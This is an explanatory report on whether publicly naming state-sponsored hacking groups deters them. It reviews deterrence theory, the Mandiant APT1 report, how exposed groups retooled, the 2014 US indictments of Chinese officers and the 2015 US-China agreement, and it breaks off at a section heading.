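# Does Public Exposure Deter State Hackers? The Record and What It Means for AI Supply-Chain Attacks

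## How exposure could deter a state from hacking

Many governments pay people to break into computer systems abroad to read secrets, steal money and designs, or damage equipment. For years, victims usually hid these intrusions, and intelligence services that knew who was responsible usually kept it secret. From about 2013, security companies, and then governments, began to publish detailed accounts of these operations and name the states behind them.

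Specialists call identifying who was behind a hack "attribution" and announcing the result "public attribution". "Exposure" is a broader term for any publication by a government, company or journalist that reveals an operation, its methods or who carried it out.

Exposing state hackers is partly meant to deter further attacks. Security experts have long disputed whether it does, and the question has recently become a practical one for AI developers. They build their products largely from parts that other people publish, such as code packages, trained models and training data. A state that secretly alters one of these parts can reach everyone who builds on it, and some of the states capable of doing this have little reputation to lose.

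### Punishment, denial, entanglement and norms

Deterring someone means persuading them that they would lose more from an act than they would gain. Deterrence by punishment makes an attacker expect a penalty afterwards, as the threat of prison does for burglars. Deterrence by denial makes the attack unlikely to succeed or not worth the effort, as a good safe does for burglary.

Both depend on what the attacker believes. *Beyond Denial* (Siebens, Pytlak and Scoggin, 2025), a Stimson Center report, argues that a threat of punishment works only if the attacker knows which acts will bring a response and believes that the defender is able and willing to carry it out. According to the report, states have been vague about what they will not tolerate in cyberspace, and often unwilling to accept the consequences of imposing a penalty severe enough to hurt the attacker.

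Nuclear strategists relied on punishment because nobody had a good defence against a nuclear attack. Early writers on cyberspace favoured denial because a threat to punish means little if the defender cannot identify the attacker. An intruder can route an attack through machines in several countries or plant clues that point to somebody else. Joseph Nye, a political scientist at Harvard, thought these two options too narrow and added two more mechanisms, entanglement and norms, in his 2017 article *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace*.

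Entanglement means that attacker and victim depend on each other so much that a successful attack hurts both. Nye gives an example from 2009, when China's army urged the government to sell some of its dollar holdings to punish the United States for selling arms to Taiwan. The central bank pointed out what the sale would cost China, and the government sided with the bank. A Chinese attack on the American power grid would similarly hurt China, while North Korea has much less to lose in this way because its links to the world economy are weak.

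Norms are shared rules about acceptable conduct, and a state that breaks one loses some of its standing. Nye doubted that governments could ban particular hacking tools, since the same program can have legitimate or hostile uses. He thought a taboo on certain targets, such as civilian infrastructure in peacetime, was more promising, though in 2017 he judged such norms to be at an early stage.

Punishment usually depends on identifying the attacker, and norms do to some degree, but denial and entanglement can work without it. Naming a state therefore mainly affects punishment and norms, although the technical details often published with the name can also help with denial.

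*Cyber Deterrence Revisited* (Soesanto, 2022) sharply criticizes entanglement and finds no example that supports it. It points out that allies spy on one another, and that hackers with suspected links to North Korea targeted Chinese security researchers even though the regime cannot survive without Chinese trade. But these are cases of spying and theft, and Nye's claim was mainly about major attacks. Soesanto's stronger counterexample is Triton, malware that intruders planted in a Saudi refinery in 2017 and that could disable the plant's safety systems. The security company FireEye linked it to a Russian state institute, and Russia was courting Saudi business at the time. The case suggests that commercial ties can fail to restrain an attacker even when lives are at risk, though one case cannot show how often such ties work.

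### Three costs of exposure

Suppose a government announces that a rival's intelligence service broke into its foreign ministry, and publishes the malicious code and the addresses of the servers used in the break-in. This can hurt the rival in several ways, which people tend to conflate when they argue about naming state hackers.

Exposure can harm an attacker by making others think worse of it, but how much depends heavily on who the attacker is. Egloff, in *Why Do States Publicly Attribute Cyber Intrusions?*, separates "camera-shy" states from those that do not care about a public outing, some of which may see strategic value in the recognition. There is little evidence that exposure shames states. Martha Finnemore and Duncan Hollis write in *Beyond Naming and Shaming* (2020) that accused states deny the charge or decline to comment and do not change their behaviour. Hurel and Mott, in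 *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World* (2025), add that public shaming may embolden an adversary, at least at first.

Exposure can disrupt an attacker's operations by making published tools, servers or methods stop working. Defenders search their networks for indicators of compromise, which are technical traces such as a server address or the fingerprint of a malicious file. The attacker has to replace whatever defenders can now recognise and find out how the operation leaked. Egloff thinks both jobs can be gruelling. Nye points out that a victim can penalise an attacker without identifying them, by publishing their code so that others can patch against it. The attacker loses most if the code relied on a zero-day, a flaw previously unknown to defenders, which can be expensive to find or buy, while a group that works with free, widely available tools loses little.

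A follow-on penalty is a sanction, criminal charge, expulsion or counter-operation that exposure makes possible. Identifying individuals matters a great deal here, since a government cannot freeze the assets of a person it has not identified. The evidence on sanctions is mostly informed opinion. British, American and European Union officials discussed them at a meeting of RUSI, a British defence institute. RUSI's report on the meeting, summarised in Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Cyber Ecosystems Weakened by Sanctions, Report Reveals*, concluded that sanctions can push underground networks to distance themselves from the people sanctioned. A RUSI researcher quoted in Computer Weekly said that sanctions "rarely stop operations outright" but can make them riskier and less profitable. Soesanto was more pessimistic, noting that by 2022 the United States had put close to 200 people and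 companies under cyber-related sanctions, with no discernible drop in activity from China, Iran, North Korea or Russia. Snyder (2026), in *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium*, accepts that counter-operations to disrupt hostile hackers may impose costs, but thinks them unlikely to bring long-term stability.

The claim that "naming deters" can mean that states fear disgrace, the loss of their tools, or what the accuser will do next. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. If a group goes quiet after a report reveals both its server addresses and its government's name, it may have done so only because the addresses were exposed. Under the heading "deterrence by detection", Siebens and colleagues describe a vaguer fear, in which an attacker may hold back because it expects to be caught and cannot tell what would follow. They regard this as fairly weak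 without a credible threat of punishment.

Publishing can be useful even if it doesn't deter the adversary. Egloff mentions the American National Security Agency's finding that defenders respond faster when they are warned which adversary is exploiting a flaw.

### The attacker's choice as an inequality

An attacker who weighs costs against benefits will hold back when:

(chance of being named × loss if named) + cost of the attack > chance of success × gain

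The loss a state suffers if named is the sum of the damage to its reputation, the damage to its operations and any penalties that follow. Punishment and norms increase what a state stands to lose by hacking. Denial also reduces the expected gain, because good defences make an attack both more expensive and less likely to succeed. Entanglement reduces the gain because some of the damage falls on the attacking state itself.

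The numbers below are invented, and the units are arbitrary. All three attackers consider the same operation, which isolates the effect of naming. The operation costs 2, succeeds half the time and yields 20, so the expected gain is 0.5 × 20 = 10. The chance that someone names the attacker is also one half. The company is tempted to break into a competitor.

| Invented attacker | Reputational cost | Operational cost | Follow-on penalty | Total loss if named | Expected cost | Choice, given an expected gain of 10 |
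|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal group | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0.5 × 4 + 2 = 4 | Attacks |
| Intelligence service | 1 | 5 | 4 | 10 | 0.5 × 10 + 2 = 7 | Attacks |
| Company with customers | 150 | 5 | 45 | 200 | 0.5 × 200 + 2 = 102 | Holds back |

The expected gain exceeds the cost of the attack by 8, so naming deters an attacker only if the chance of being named times the resulting loss is more than 8. That requires a chance above 4% for the company and above 80% for the intelligence service. The criminal group would attack even if it were certain to be named, because it would lose only 4.

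If the chance of being named is 50%, the penalty for being named would have to rise from 4 to more than 10 to deter the intelligence service. Better defences could also deter it if they cut the chance of success from 50% to 30%, because its expected gain would then fall to 6, below its expected cost of 7. The criminal group, with an expected cost of 4, would still attack. If nobody can trace the operation, no one risks the penalty for being named, and even the company faces a cost of 2 against an expected gain of 10.

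The inequality simplifies by assuming that all three losses occur only when the attacker is named, but its tools can become useless even if it isn't. If defenders have an 80% chance of finding and publishing the intelligence service's tools, but still only a 50% chance of naming it, the service's expected cost is 0.8 × 5 + 0.5 × (1 + 4) + 2 = 8.5. If naming were impossible, the expected cost would be 6, with the lost tools accounting for 4 of that.

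Real attackers do not weigh their options this formally, and different parts of a state may see the same risk very differently. Nye gives the example of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and foreign ministry. The officers who order an operation may not be the people who have to explain it abroad. Exposure probably also deters less with repetition, since a state that others have accused a dozen times has little standing left to lose. Some intruders may want to be discovered. Nye wondered whether Russian and Chinese malware in the American power grid was meant to be found, as a reminder of what those countries could do. Formal models of attribution also account for the chance that the defender blames the wrong state.

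### Why one tampered update reaches many victims

Nye listed supply chains as one of the three main routes of attack, along with networks and human insiders. He was thinking mainly of electronic parts, but software supply-chain attacks have become at least as important. In these attacks, the intruder tampers with software the victims already trust, and the software then reaches them through its normal distribution.

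A software company writes code, runs it through a build system that turns it into a finished program, adds a digital signature and puts it on an update server. Customers' computers fetch the update, often automatically, check the signature and install the file. A valid signature shows that the file came from the holder of the company's signing key and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the code was clean when the company signed it. An intruder who gets into the build system before signing can therefore send malicious code to every customer under the company's name, as happened with SolarWinds in 2020. NotPetya also spread through a tampered update, in 2017.

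Open-source software spreads the risk further. Developers download reusable code from public package registries such as npm and PyPI. Each package may rely on several others, which in turn rely on others, so a tampered package can end up in the products of people who have never heard of it.

In terms of the inequality, a supply-chain attack is attractive because one operation brings many chances of gain. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that breaking into a firm takes 2 units of effort, so breaking into 100 firms one at a time takes 200. If corrupting an update that all 100 install takes 10, the attacker gets the same reach for a twentieth of the effort. But each extra recipient might notice something odd, and an intelligence service that wanted the mail of three ministries may end up inside thousands of unrelated companies, giving their governments a grievance too.

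### What the intruder wants

States tolerate some kinds of intrusion much more readily than others, which changes what an attacker can expect to lose.

Espionage collects information for political or military use. Governments practise it abroad even though they forbid it at home. Siebens and colleagues think they usually avoid punishing it harshly because they do not want to be punished the same way for their own spying. Theft here means taking money or commercial secrets for profit. The United States has long maintained that stealing designs to help a country's own companies is different from ordinary spying, a distinction China did not accept until 2015.

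Sabotage destroys data or disrupts equipment. If the damage is severe enough, other states may treat it as an armed attack and respond with conventional force.

Pre-positioning means gaining access now for use in a later conflict. Hurel and Mott distinguish it from espionage because the intruder steals no data, but keeps a way in and conceals both the access and the intention. Western and non-Western governments have reportedly both done it. Its targets call it unacceptable, but Hurel and Mott note that international law does not treat it as illegal, which leaves an accuser with less to appeal to. Siebens and colleagues point out that once the victim knows about the access, it can work as a threat and so help the intruder by deterring the victim.

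These categories are hard to apply from outside. Nye observes that before anyone uses malicious code, it can be difficult to tell whether an intruder put it there to spy or to destroy. Specialists disagree even about famous cases. Siebens and colleagues give Salt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign against American telecoms companies, as an example of espionage, while Hurel and Mott discuss it as pre-positioning.

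### Attacks that never happened

It is hard to know whether exposure deters attacks, because a deterred attack leaves no trace. Nye noted in 2017 that people had been warning of a "cyber-Pearl Harbor" since the 1990s and that none had come. Deterrence might explain this, or states might never have wanted to attack. Soesanto criticizes some researchers for treating the absence of very severe attacks as proof that deterrence works, which is circular unless they can show why the attackers held back.

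The same gap can make exposure look less effective than it is. In an invented example, an intelligence service that would have run 20 operations next year runs 12 after a government names it. Investigators find some of the 12 but cannot see the 8 that never happened, so the naming looks like a complete failure. If a state hacks again after exposure, deterrence failed in that case, but this does not show that exposure never works or that other states learned nothing from watching.

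Deterred attacks would be invisible, but that gives no reason to think there were any. Anyone who claims that naming works still needs positive evidence. Nye advises reconstructing, case by case, how a decision was made and what would otherwise have happened. This is difficult when the decision was made inside a foreign intelligence service.

In *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?*, Booth and Reddie (2026) used a wargame called Tantalus to observe attacks that players planned and then dropped. Players chose an action, received any threats from other players, and could then change their minds. Across 394 games and 1,090 players, threats were about as likely to stop a planned cyber operation as a planned conventional attack, but players made them far less often when they feared a cyber operation. The result counts against the view that hacking is inherently impossible to deter. It is weaker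 evidence about exposure, because Tantalus players heard a threat before they acted, whereas a public accusation comes after the event and often has no stated penalty attached. Booth and Reddie also acknowledge that players may not behave as real officials would.

What exposed hackers do next is easier to observe, but describing it takes finer categories than "stopped" and "carried on". A group that stops has given up this kind of operation, while one that pauses may only be waiting for attention to fade. Switching targets suggests that the group now considers one victim less worth attacking but has not changed its view of others, so only that victim benefits. A group that retools has replaced its exposed tools and infrastructure and carried on, which means it judged the work still worthwhile despite the disruption. From outside, a pause or a switch to tools that investigators don't yet recognise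 can look exactly like a stop for months.

By 2022, Soesanto knew of only one exposed hacking group that had vanished: APT3, also known as Boyusec, after anonymous activists revealed the identities of people behind it in April and May 2017. The disappearance of the group's name does not prove that its members found other work. Between March and June 2019, someone leaked the tools, source code and victim list of the Iranian group Oilrig. The group kept using some of the old tools and introduced a series of new ones from July. Soesanto thinks the leak probably made life hellish for the team in the short term and forced it to innovate in the long run.

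## Reports that named hacking groups, 2013–2019

### Mandiant and Unit 61398

On 18 February 2013 Mandiant, an American company that investigates network break-ins for the victims, published a long report on a group it called APT1. APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", the industry's term for a skilled group, usually working for a state, that gets into a network and stays there. Mandiant's *APT1* (2013) accused the group of stealing data from 141 organisations in 20 industries since 2006. The hackers kept their access for almost a year on average, and they took 6.5 terabytes from one victim in ten months.

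Mandiant concluded that APT1 was Unit 61398 of China's army, which worked from a 12-storey building in Shanghai. The evidence was circumstantial but extensive. Investigators recorded the hackers logging in to their attack servers 1,905 times, over 97% of them from Shanghai addresses and computers using simplified Chinese. The unit's mission and resources also matched APT1's. Mandiant acknowledged one other "unlikely" possibility, that a second secret organisation was doing the same work just outside the unit's gates. It described three of the hackers by their online nicknames and released more than 3,000 indicators of compromise.

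Mandiant said it hoped to "temporarily increase the costs" of the unit's operations, and it expected the hackers to change their methods and become harder to follow. Kevin Mandia, the company's founder, also hoped that solid proof would help the American government end the attacks through diplomacy, according to IBM's summary of a talk he gave a year later. The New York Times' *Chinese Hackers Resume Attacks on U.S. Targets* (2013) reported that Obama administration officials hoped "naming and shaming" would lead China's new leaders to crack down on the hackers, or at least to make them more subtle.

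The unit reacted within a day of the Monday-night release. *Cyber Defense in a Post APT 1 World*, a Mandiant presentation (Essner, 2014), reports that on Tuesday the hackers took exposed web addresses out of service, changed the registration records, removed their tools from victims' machines and emptied the folders they had been working in. They also planted new backdoors, or hidden ways of getting back in.

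Mandiant told the New York Times that by mid-May the unit was back at 60 to 70% of its earlier level. It was attacking many of the same victims from new servers, with slightly modified versions of the same malware. According to Mandiant's next annual review, quoted in SiliconANGLE's *China's APT groups can't stop hacking US* (2014), the unit took 160 days to return to normal. If it did nothing for six weeks, then climbed steadily to 65% by mid-May and 100% by late July, it would have lost very roughly three months' work in a campaign that had already run for seven years. That is more or less the loss Mandiant had hoped for.

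Shame does not explain the pause very well. Mandiant had kept some of its indicators unpublished, and Essner reports that the unit did not change the parts of its operation that those indicators covered. Hackers under orders to stop embarrassing their government would presumably have dropped everything they could. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2013), which advises Congress, cites a newspaper report that American officials gave internet providers hundreds of the unit's addresses on the day Mandiant published, so that the providers could protect their customers. *Chinese cyber spying may justify sanctions, US panel says* (2013), an AFP story, reports that the commission saw activity fall for only about a month and thought this sharing might have caused the fall. If so, much of the effect came from denying the hackers access, which the providers could have done just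 as well if nobody had named China.

The New Year holiday in February may also explain some of the initial silence, because Chinese groups normally went quiet then. Mandiant compared 2013 with the previous three years and found that APT1 came back later than usual. The late return is therefore better evidence of an effect than the initial silence.

Mandiant's staff gave conflicting accounts of how far the effect spread. Essner says all the suspected Chinese groups acted in coordination after the report, and takes this as a sign of central control. But in 2013 Mandiant's Dan McWhorter, quoted in CRN's *Mandiant*, said the other groups "were not directly affected", and Mandia told the New York Times that other groups in uniform "didn't even bother" to slow down. Essner's claim takes up only a few lines on a slide, which is not enough to overturn two statements made much closer to the events.

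There is even less sign that exposure changed what China wanted. In November 2013 a Mandiant spokeswoman said the hackers were "still stealing the same type of data from the same industries" (Timmons, 2013). Mandiant also saw Chinese groups widen their interests that year, beyond product designs to executives' emails, negotiation plans and the minutes of meetings (*China Expands Cyber Spying*, The Diplomat, 2014). Larry Wortzel, a member of the commission, told Congress that the report had "merely" led the unit to change its tools and infrastructure (*China's Military Modernization and Cyber Activities*, Wortzel, 2014).

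The hope that the report would help diplomacy was never fairly tested, because a few months later Edward Snowden leaked documents on America's own surveillance, which gave Beijing an easy answer to the accusation. Observers cited by the commission thought the leaks had set American efforts back by at least six months. In 2014 the United States turned to criminal charges against Chinese officers.

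### Groups before and after exposure

FireEye, the security company that bought Mandiant, had watched many other hacking groups go through public exposure. Two of its analysts, Kristen Dennesen and Marcin Siedlarz, compared several of them in *Hide and Seek*, a talk at the 2016 RSA security conference. They concluded that exposure is "a major trigger for behavioral change", but few of the changes they found involved a group quitting.

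The criminal group FIN4 was the exception, as it appeared to shut down entirely after a report on it came out on 1 December 2014. It had targeted more than 100 organisations for information that would give it an advantage in trading shares. It added dozens of new targets in the week before the report, so it does not seem to have been winding down already.

APT28, which works for Russia, kept operating while researchers published more than 20 reports on its methods between October 2014 and October 2015. It changed its phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving up a password or opening a malicious file) several times, and it used five zero-days between April and October 2015. The day after a blog post in July exposed one of these, the group redirected the web address involved to the network of Trend Micro, a security company that tracked it. The analysts took this as a sign that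 the group read the research and was "none too pleased".

APT28's later history does not suggest that publicity made it more cautious. Trend Micro's *Two Years of Pawn Storm* (2017), which calls the group Pawn Storm, describes its attempts to influence public opinion. FireEye researchers quoted in IBTimes UK's *How Russia hacks* thought the group kept developing its tools "almost certainly" to stay effective under greater scrutiny. That is plausible, but a well-funded intelligence service would probably have built new tools over those years anyway.

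Most of the other groups changed their tools, some very quickly. APT12, a Chinese group that had broken into the New York Times, used a backdoor called Riptide. In June 2014 the security company Arbor Networks published a detailed paper on it. APT12 soon switched to a replacement, Hightide, which encrypted its traffic more heavily, and later to another, Waterspout. FireEye described one of APT3's campaigns on 23 June 2015. The group continued the campaign, and by the next day it had written new phishing emails, renamed its files, altered the attack code, pointed new malware at new servers and removed the step that profiled each victim's computer.

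In October 2014 a coalition of companies tried to wipe out APT17's most valuable tools, above all one named Hikit, and published material to help victims find them. The coalition expected the group to retool but wanted to make its work harder. FireEye last saw a new Hikit file on a victim's machine on 28 September, so the tool does seem to have gone. But its analysts list ten other tools that APT17 used in those years, and by February 2015 the group was routinely adding encryption to one of them.

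APT17 needed only a small change to its malware to recover from a second action against it. The malware, Blackcoffee, found its servers by reading a coded address that the hackers had hidden on a Microsoft website between two marker phrases, which imitated "Microsoft" and "Corporation". FireEye and Microsoft shut this down and published the technique in May 2015. By August, a modified version of Blackcoffee was attacking Japanese organisations, with a misspelt "love you 4 ever" as the new marker.

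### Who can afford to stop

Dennesen and Siedlarz attributed the difference between FIN4 and APT28 to their incentives. FIN4 was opportunistic. It chose its own victims, and if this line of crime became too risky, it could keep its profits and try something else. An intelligence unit works to requirements that somebody else sets. If a defence ministry wants to know what a neighbour's army is planning, the unit still has to find out after a report exposes its malware. In the previous section's inequality, the gain belongs mostly to the unit's superiors, and the hackers have no authority to give it up.

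This explanation is sensible, but it rests on very few cases, and fear of prison would explain FIN4 equally well. The analysts' own slides also include a case that fits the explanation poorly. On 8 and 9 March 2016, blogs by two security companies described malicious documents that carried malware called Punchbuggy. The suspected attackers were after money, so on this theory they were free to leave, but they scrambled the code in their documents on 10 March and changed it again in May.

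Some espionage groups also shut down after being exposed. Evron and Raz (2016), in *APT reports and OPSEC evolution*, mention Red October, which had operated for five years before researchers exposed it and it dismantled itself, and The Mask, which shut down about four hours after a blog post about it. These cases make Soesanto's count of one vanished group look low, although either team could have returned with tools that nobody connected to it.

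Part of the explanation may be that early reports frightened hackers mainly because they were new. Kurt Baumgartner, a researcher at the security company Kaspersky, recalled in 2016 that exposed espionage groups used to shut down their infrastructure at once and sometimes stayed away for years. By then, he and his colleagues were seeing groups continue operating after exposure. Perhaps the first groups to be exposed feared consequences that never came, and later groups learned from their example.

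APT3 is a rare case of a group exposed in two ways. It adapted within a day of FireEye publishing its methods in 2015, but disappeared after the 2017 leak of its members' identities. This fits the idea that identifying members disrupts a group more than exposing its methods, but the events were two years apart, and much else could have changed in that time.

The FireEye comparison has serious limits as evidence about deterrence. The analysts warned that they could report only what their company could see. They chose cases that illustrated their points, and because all groups eventually replace their malware, they needed a similar set of unexposed groups for comparison, which they didn't have. In some cases the timing suggests that exposure caused the change. APT3 rewrote its campaign the day after a blog post, which was probably not a coincidence. Timing is much weaker evidence for APT28,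 because reports on the group came out so often that almost anything it did followed one.

### Free quality control

Gadi Evron and Inbar Raz, who both worked at security companies, thought that the reports often did harm. In their view, a typical public report gave the hackers the kind of testing that software makers pay for, free of charge, by showing them which parts of an operation defenders had noticed and how.

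They also argued that defenders got the smaller share of the benefit from these reports. Most of a typical report was malware analysis, which interests malware researchers but does little to help someone protect a company. Indicators of compromise were useful but went out of date quickly. Reports less often explained how the intruders got in, which is harder for attackers to change, and rarely covered what the intruders were looking for, which would show defenders where to concentrate. Some companies published only part of a report for publicity and kept the full version for paying customers.

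Evron and Raz's examples of attackers learning are not very convincing. APT1 had registered different parts of its malware under the same name and email address, which helped investigators connect them. The Russian programmers behind Turla, a later and more sophisticated operation, hid their location with satellite connections. Evron and Raz say the Russians had "clearly absorbed" the lesson, but offer no evidence that the programmers got the idea from the APT1 report.

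APT12's heavier encryption after the Riptide paper is a better example. *Walking in your enemy's shadow* (2017), a Kaspersky paper, says that some attackers openly adopt other groups' methods and use public reports, so attackers whom a report doesn't mention can also learn from it. Columbia SIPA's *The Impact of Information Disclosures on APT Operations* (2020) warned that disclosure may make attackers more sophisticated and resilient.

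But many groups changed only as much as they had to. APT1 replaced the parts that Mandiant had published and kept the rest. APT17 changed a marker phrase. Dennesen and Siedlarz summed up this attitude as "If it ain't broke, don't fix it." They also point out that attackers change their behaviour when a victim detects them or throws them out, so withholding reports would not stop them from learning. The free-testing objection is strongest against reports that reveal a lot about investigators' methods and give defenders little they can use.

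### What most groups did, and who benefited

In November 2019 the British defence company BAE Systems published a wider review of groups that researchers, governments and campaigners had exposed. According to Dark Reading's *Disclosure Does Little to Dissuade Cyber Spies*, the review found that a few early groups had gone quiet but most had changed their infrastructure and continued. Even the apparent successes were doubtful. An Iranian operation known as Cleaver ceased after a report in late 2014, but its members may have returned as OilRig in autumn 2015, a theory BAE could not confirm. Iranian hacking of aerospace, defence and energy companies resumed at about that time.

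In 2017, researchers exposed attacks by the Chinese group APT10 on companies that run other firms' computer systems. The group kept operating, but it dropped some tools and began using different tools, targets and servers for each campaign, which made its work harder to map. This is probably the best example for Evron and Raz's argument, since the group improved its whole way of working. Groups rarely retaliated, but BAE gave the example of Charming Kitten, an Iranian group that impersonated the security company ClearSky and one of its researchers after ClearSky exposed it.

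Saher Naumaan, an analyst at BAE, thought that groups no longer felt they had to disappear because states had come to accept espionage as normal. She still considered disclosure worthwhile because attackers had to spend resources on new servers and tools, though she thought this burden had shrunk as researchers moved from long reports to quick posts on Twitter.

Even if public reports don't deter hackers, they are worth publishing because they help victims discover intrusions. In Essner's figures, from Mandiant's work in 2011 and 2012, 63% of breached companies learned of the intrusion from somebody outside. APT1's victims had been losing data for a year on average. Dennesen and Siedlarz note that a public report prompts security companies to rush to detect the activity it describes and defenders to search their own networks. A victim who finds the old tools can close the way in and work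 out what the hackers took, even if they return with new tools.

Evron and Raz wanted companies to disclose breaches immediately, explain how the attackers got in and spend less effort identifying them. Mandiant disagreed about the last point, because without a firm link to China people could dismiss the thefts as scattered crime. Prompt disclosure and attribution can also conflict. Proving who is responsible can take years of watching, as it did with APT1, and meanwhile victims who could have been warned keep losing data.

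## Criminal charges and the US–China agreement, 2014–2020

On 19 May 2014, fifteen months after Mandiant's report on Unit 61398, American prosecutors charged five of the unit's officers with hacking. The United States had never before charged another state's officials with hacking. A grand jury, a panel of citizens that decides whether evidence justifies a charge, approved 31 counts against each officer, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations*.

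The alleged victims were five companies and a steelworkers' union. Prosecutors said that Sun Kailiang stole pipe designs from Westinghouse in 2010, while the company was building nuclear power plants in China. Wen Xinyu allegedly helped take thousands of files from the solar company SolarWorld, including production costs and lawyers' messages about a trade dispute. Prosecutors also said the unit had assigned Huang Zhenyu to do programming work for a state-owned company, which included building a "secret" database of intelligence on the steel industry.

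### Why charge people who are out of reach?

The officers were safe in China and would almost certainly never stand trial. But American officials had been privately showing China evidence of theft, which Chinese officials had repeatedly rejected. John Carlin, who ran the Justice Department's national security division, said China had publicly demanded evidence "that could stand up in court", and that the charges supplied it (U.S. Department of Justice, *Assistant Attorney General for National Security John Carlin Speaks*).

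American companies had also been pressing the government to act. Hechler (2021) writes in *What Is the Point of These Nation-State Indictments?* that the State Department opposed charging Chinese officers and argued with the Justice Department for months before the charges became public. China reacted angrily, summoning the American ambassador and suspending cooperation on cyber issues, according to Tandon (2014) in *US files first charges on hacking, infuriating China*.

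*Persistent Enforcement* (Hinck and Maurer, 2020) identifies three main differences between a criminal charge and a security company's report. A charge names individuals, whereas Mandiant had given only a unit and a few nicknames. It must also meet a legal standard, because prosecutors have to convince a grand jury or a judge that there is probable cause and be ready to prove the case beyond reasonable doubt. Finally, it allows police to arrest the hacker, who takes a risk by visiting any of the more than 100 countries that have extradition treaties with the United States.

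Preparing a case to this standard is slow. Russian officers hacked the Democratic National Committee in 2016, and prosecutors did not charge them until the summer of 2018. Much of the evidence in such cases comes from spying, so a court may not accept it or an intelligence agency may not want to reveal it. In a 2014 piece for Lawfare, the Harvard law professor Jack Goldsmith wrote that if one of the Chinese officers ever came to court, prosecutors would find it "hugely difficult" to prove the charges without exposing a lot about American surveillance. Bringing charges also creates a risk that China will charge American military hackers in the same way.

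### The 2015 agreement

In April 2015 President Obama signed an order that let the Treasury freeze the American assets of people and companies responsible for serious hacking, including the theft of trade secrets for profit. By late summer, newspapers reported that the administration was preparing to use it against China. President Xi Jinping was due in Washington for a state visit in September, and Obama told business leaders that he was preparing measures to show China that "this is not just a matter of us being mildly upset".

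According to Segal and Laskai's *A New Old Threat*, Beijing responded by sending Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's highest-ranking officials, to negotiate. The press also reported that China had arrested a handful of hackers at America's request. On 25 September the two presidents announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the online theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (White House, 2015) shows that Xi made the promise in person, in similar words.

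Rollins, Lawrence and colleagues (2015) noted in *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement* that China appeared to be accepting, for the first time, the American distinction between spying for national security and spying for business. China later made similar agreements with Britain, Canada and Australia. But the pledge was not legally binding, and a hacker who stole designs from a defence contractor, or technology with both military and civilian uses, could still claim to be working for national security.

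The order of events suggests that the threat of sanctions did more than the charges to produce the pledge. The charges had been public for sixteen months without producing a pledge, but Meng came to Washington within weeks of the reports about sanctions. Xi also risked spoiling his state visit. The charges may still have helped by making the threat believable, since they showed that the United States would accept a diplomatic row over hacking. In terms of the earlier inequality, China was responding mainly to the threat of a follow-on penalty. Rollins and colleagues noted in October 2015 that the Treasury had not yet sanctioned anyone under the new order.

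### Did the hacking fall?

FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) is the main evidence that China's behaviour changed. FireEye reviewed 72 groups that it believed were based in China or served Chinese interests. It found that they had carried out 262 successful break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them at American organisations. The number of active intrusions fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016).

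Many people credited the agreement, but the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year earlier.

| Date | Event | Intrusions by Chinese groups that FireEye saw |
|---|---|---|
| February 2013 | Mandiant names Unit 61398 | About 60 active |
| April–May 2014 | The United States charges five officers on 19 May | More than 70 active in April |
| Mid-2014 | Xi continues to centralise China's military hacking | Decline begins |
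| April 2015 | Obama signs the sanctions order | Decline under way |
| August–September 2015 | Newspapers report that sanctions are coming; the two presidents reach an agreement | Further drop before Xi's visit |
| December 2015–May 2016 | China moves its military hackers into a new Strategic Support Force | Fewer than five active in May |

Some of the fall may be a result of how FireEye counted. Its monthly figures cover all active intrusions, so they also depend on how long hackers stayed inside a network. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hackers break into five companies a month and stay in each for a year. About 60 intrusions will be active at any moment. If defenders start removing the hackers after two months, the figure drops to ten, even though hackers still break into five companies a month.

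The blog emptywheel also warned that FireEye's figures might rise as companies discovered old break-ins. This would mostly affect the last few months of the count, so it cannot easily explain a decline that started two years earlier. FireEye also had no commercial reason to exaggerate the fall. It cut its 2016 revenue forecast from at least $780 million to at most $728 million and said that clean-up jobs were getting smaller and shorter, according to IBTimes UK's *Decline in Chinese hacking causes cybersecurity firm FireEye to slash jobs*.

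### Four explanations for the fall

The charges came a month after FireEye's count stood above 70 and shortly before the decline began, so the timing fits. James Lewis, a security specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), credited them in 2015 with "an amazing effect in China". One group's behaviour also looks like a response to American pressure. It stopped attacking organisations in the United States after 2014 and broke into others in Taiwan, India and Japan, though it still used hacked American servers for its work.

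But FireEye did not see the coordinated change across Chinese groups that one would expect if an order to stop had come from the top. Another group attacked chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States from mid-2014 to June 2016 without changing its tools or servers. The overall decline FireEye reported also included victims in other countries, where American charges would have mattered less. However, FireEye did not publish separate monthly figures for those victims.

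Xi's reforms could explain a decline in several countries at once. From late 2012 Xi tried to centralise control of the army and punished officials who used state resources for their own purposes. Military hackers who stole secrets for companies on the side were an obvious target. The formal reorganisation of the army's hackers did not come until the last day of 2015, much too late to have started the decline, but the anti-corruption drive began early enough. The two explanations may overlap, because American evidence about which officers were working for which companies could have been useful to Xi.

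Goldsmith and Williams (2018), in *The Failure of the United States' Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy*, attribute most of the fall to this crackdown and to stealth. They argue that Chinese hackers became better at hiding their tracks or their links to the state. If so, part of the fall was only in what FireEye could see, and exposure would have had its effect mainly by pushing the hackers to retool. FireEye's data cannot show how much of the fall came from better hiding.

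The threat of sanctions came too late to explain the start of the decline, but it is the best explanation for the extra drop just before Xi's visit. FireEye suggested that China might have arranged that drop to avoid bad publicity. According to NDTV, Kevin Mandia, who was running FireEye by then, told reporters that the sanctions threat was one of several causes.

Xi's crackdown and the charges probably both played a part in the decline, but nobody has been able to say how much each contributed. The agreement itself may also have had some effect for a while. FireEye described ten sets of intrusions at companies between late 2015 and mid-2016, and it did not report seeing hackers remove trade secrets after the agreement in any of them. The hackers still installed backdoors and stole passwords, which could have helped them steal trade secrets later, and in two cases they gathered files, apparently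 to take them.

### The return of commercial hacking

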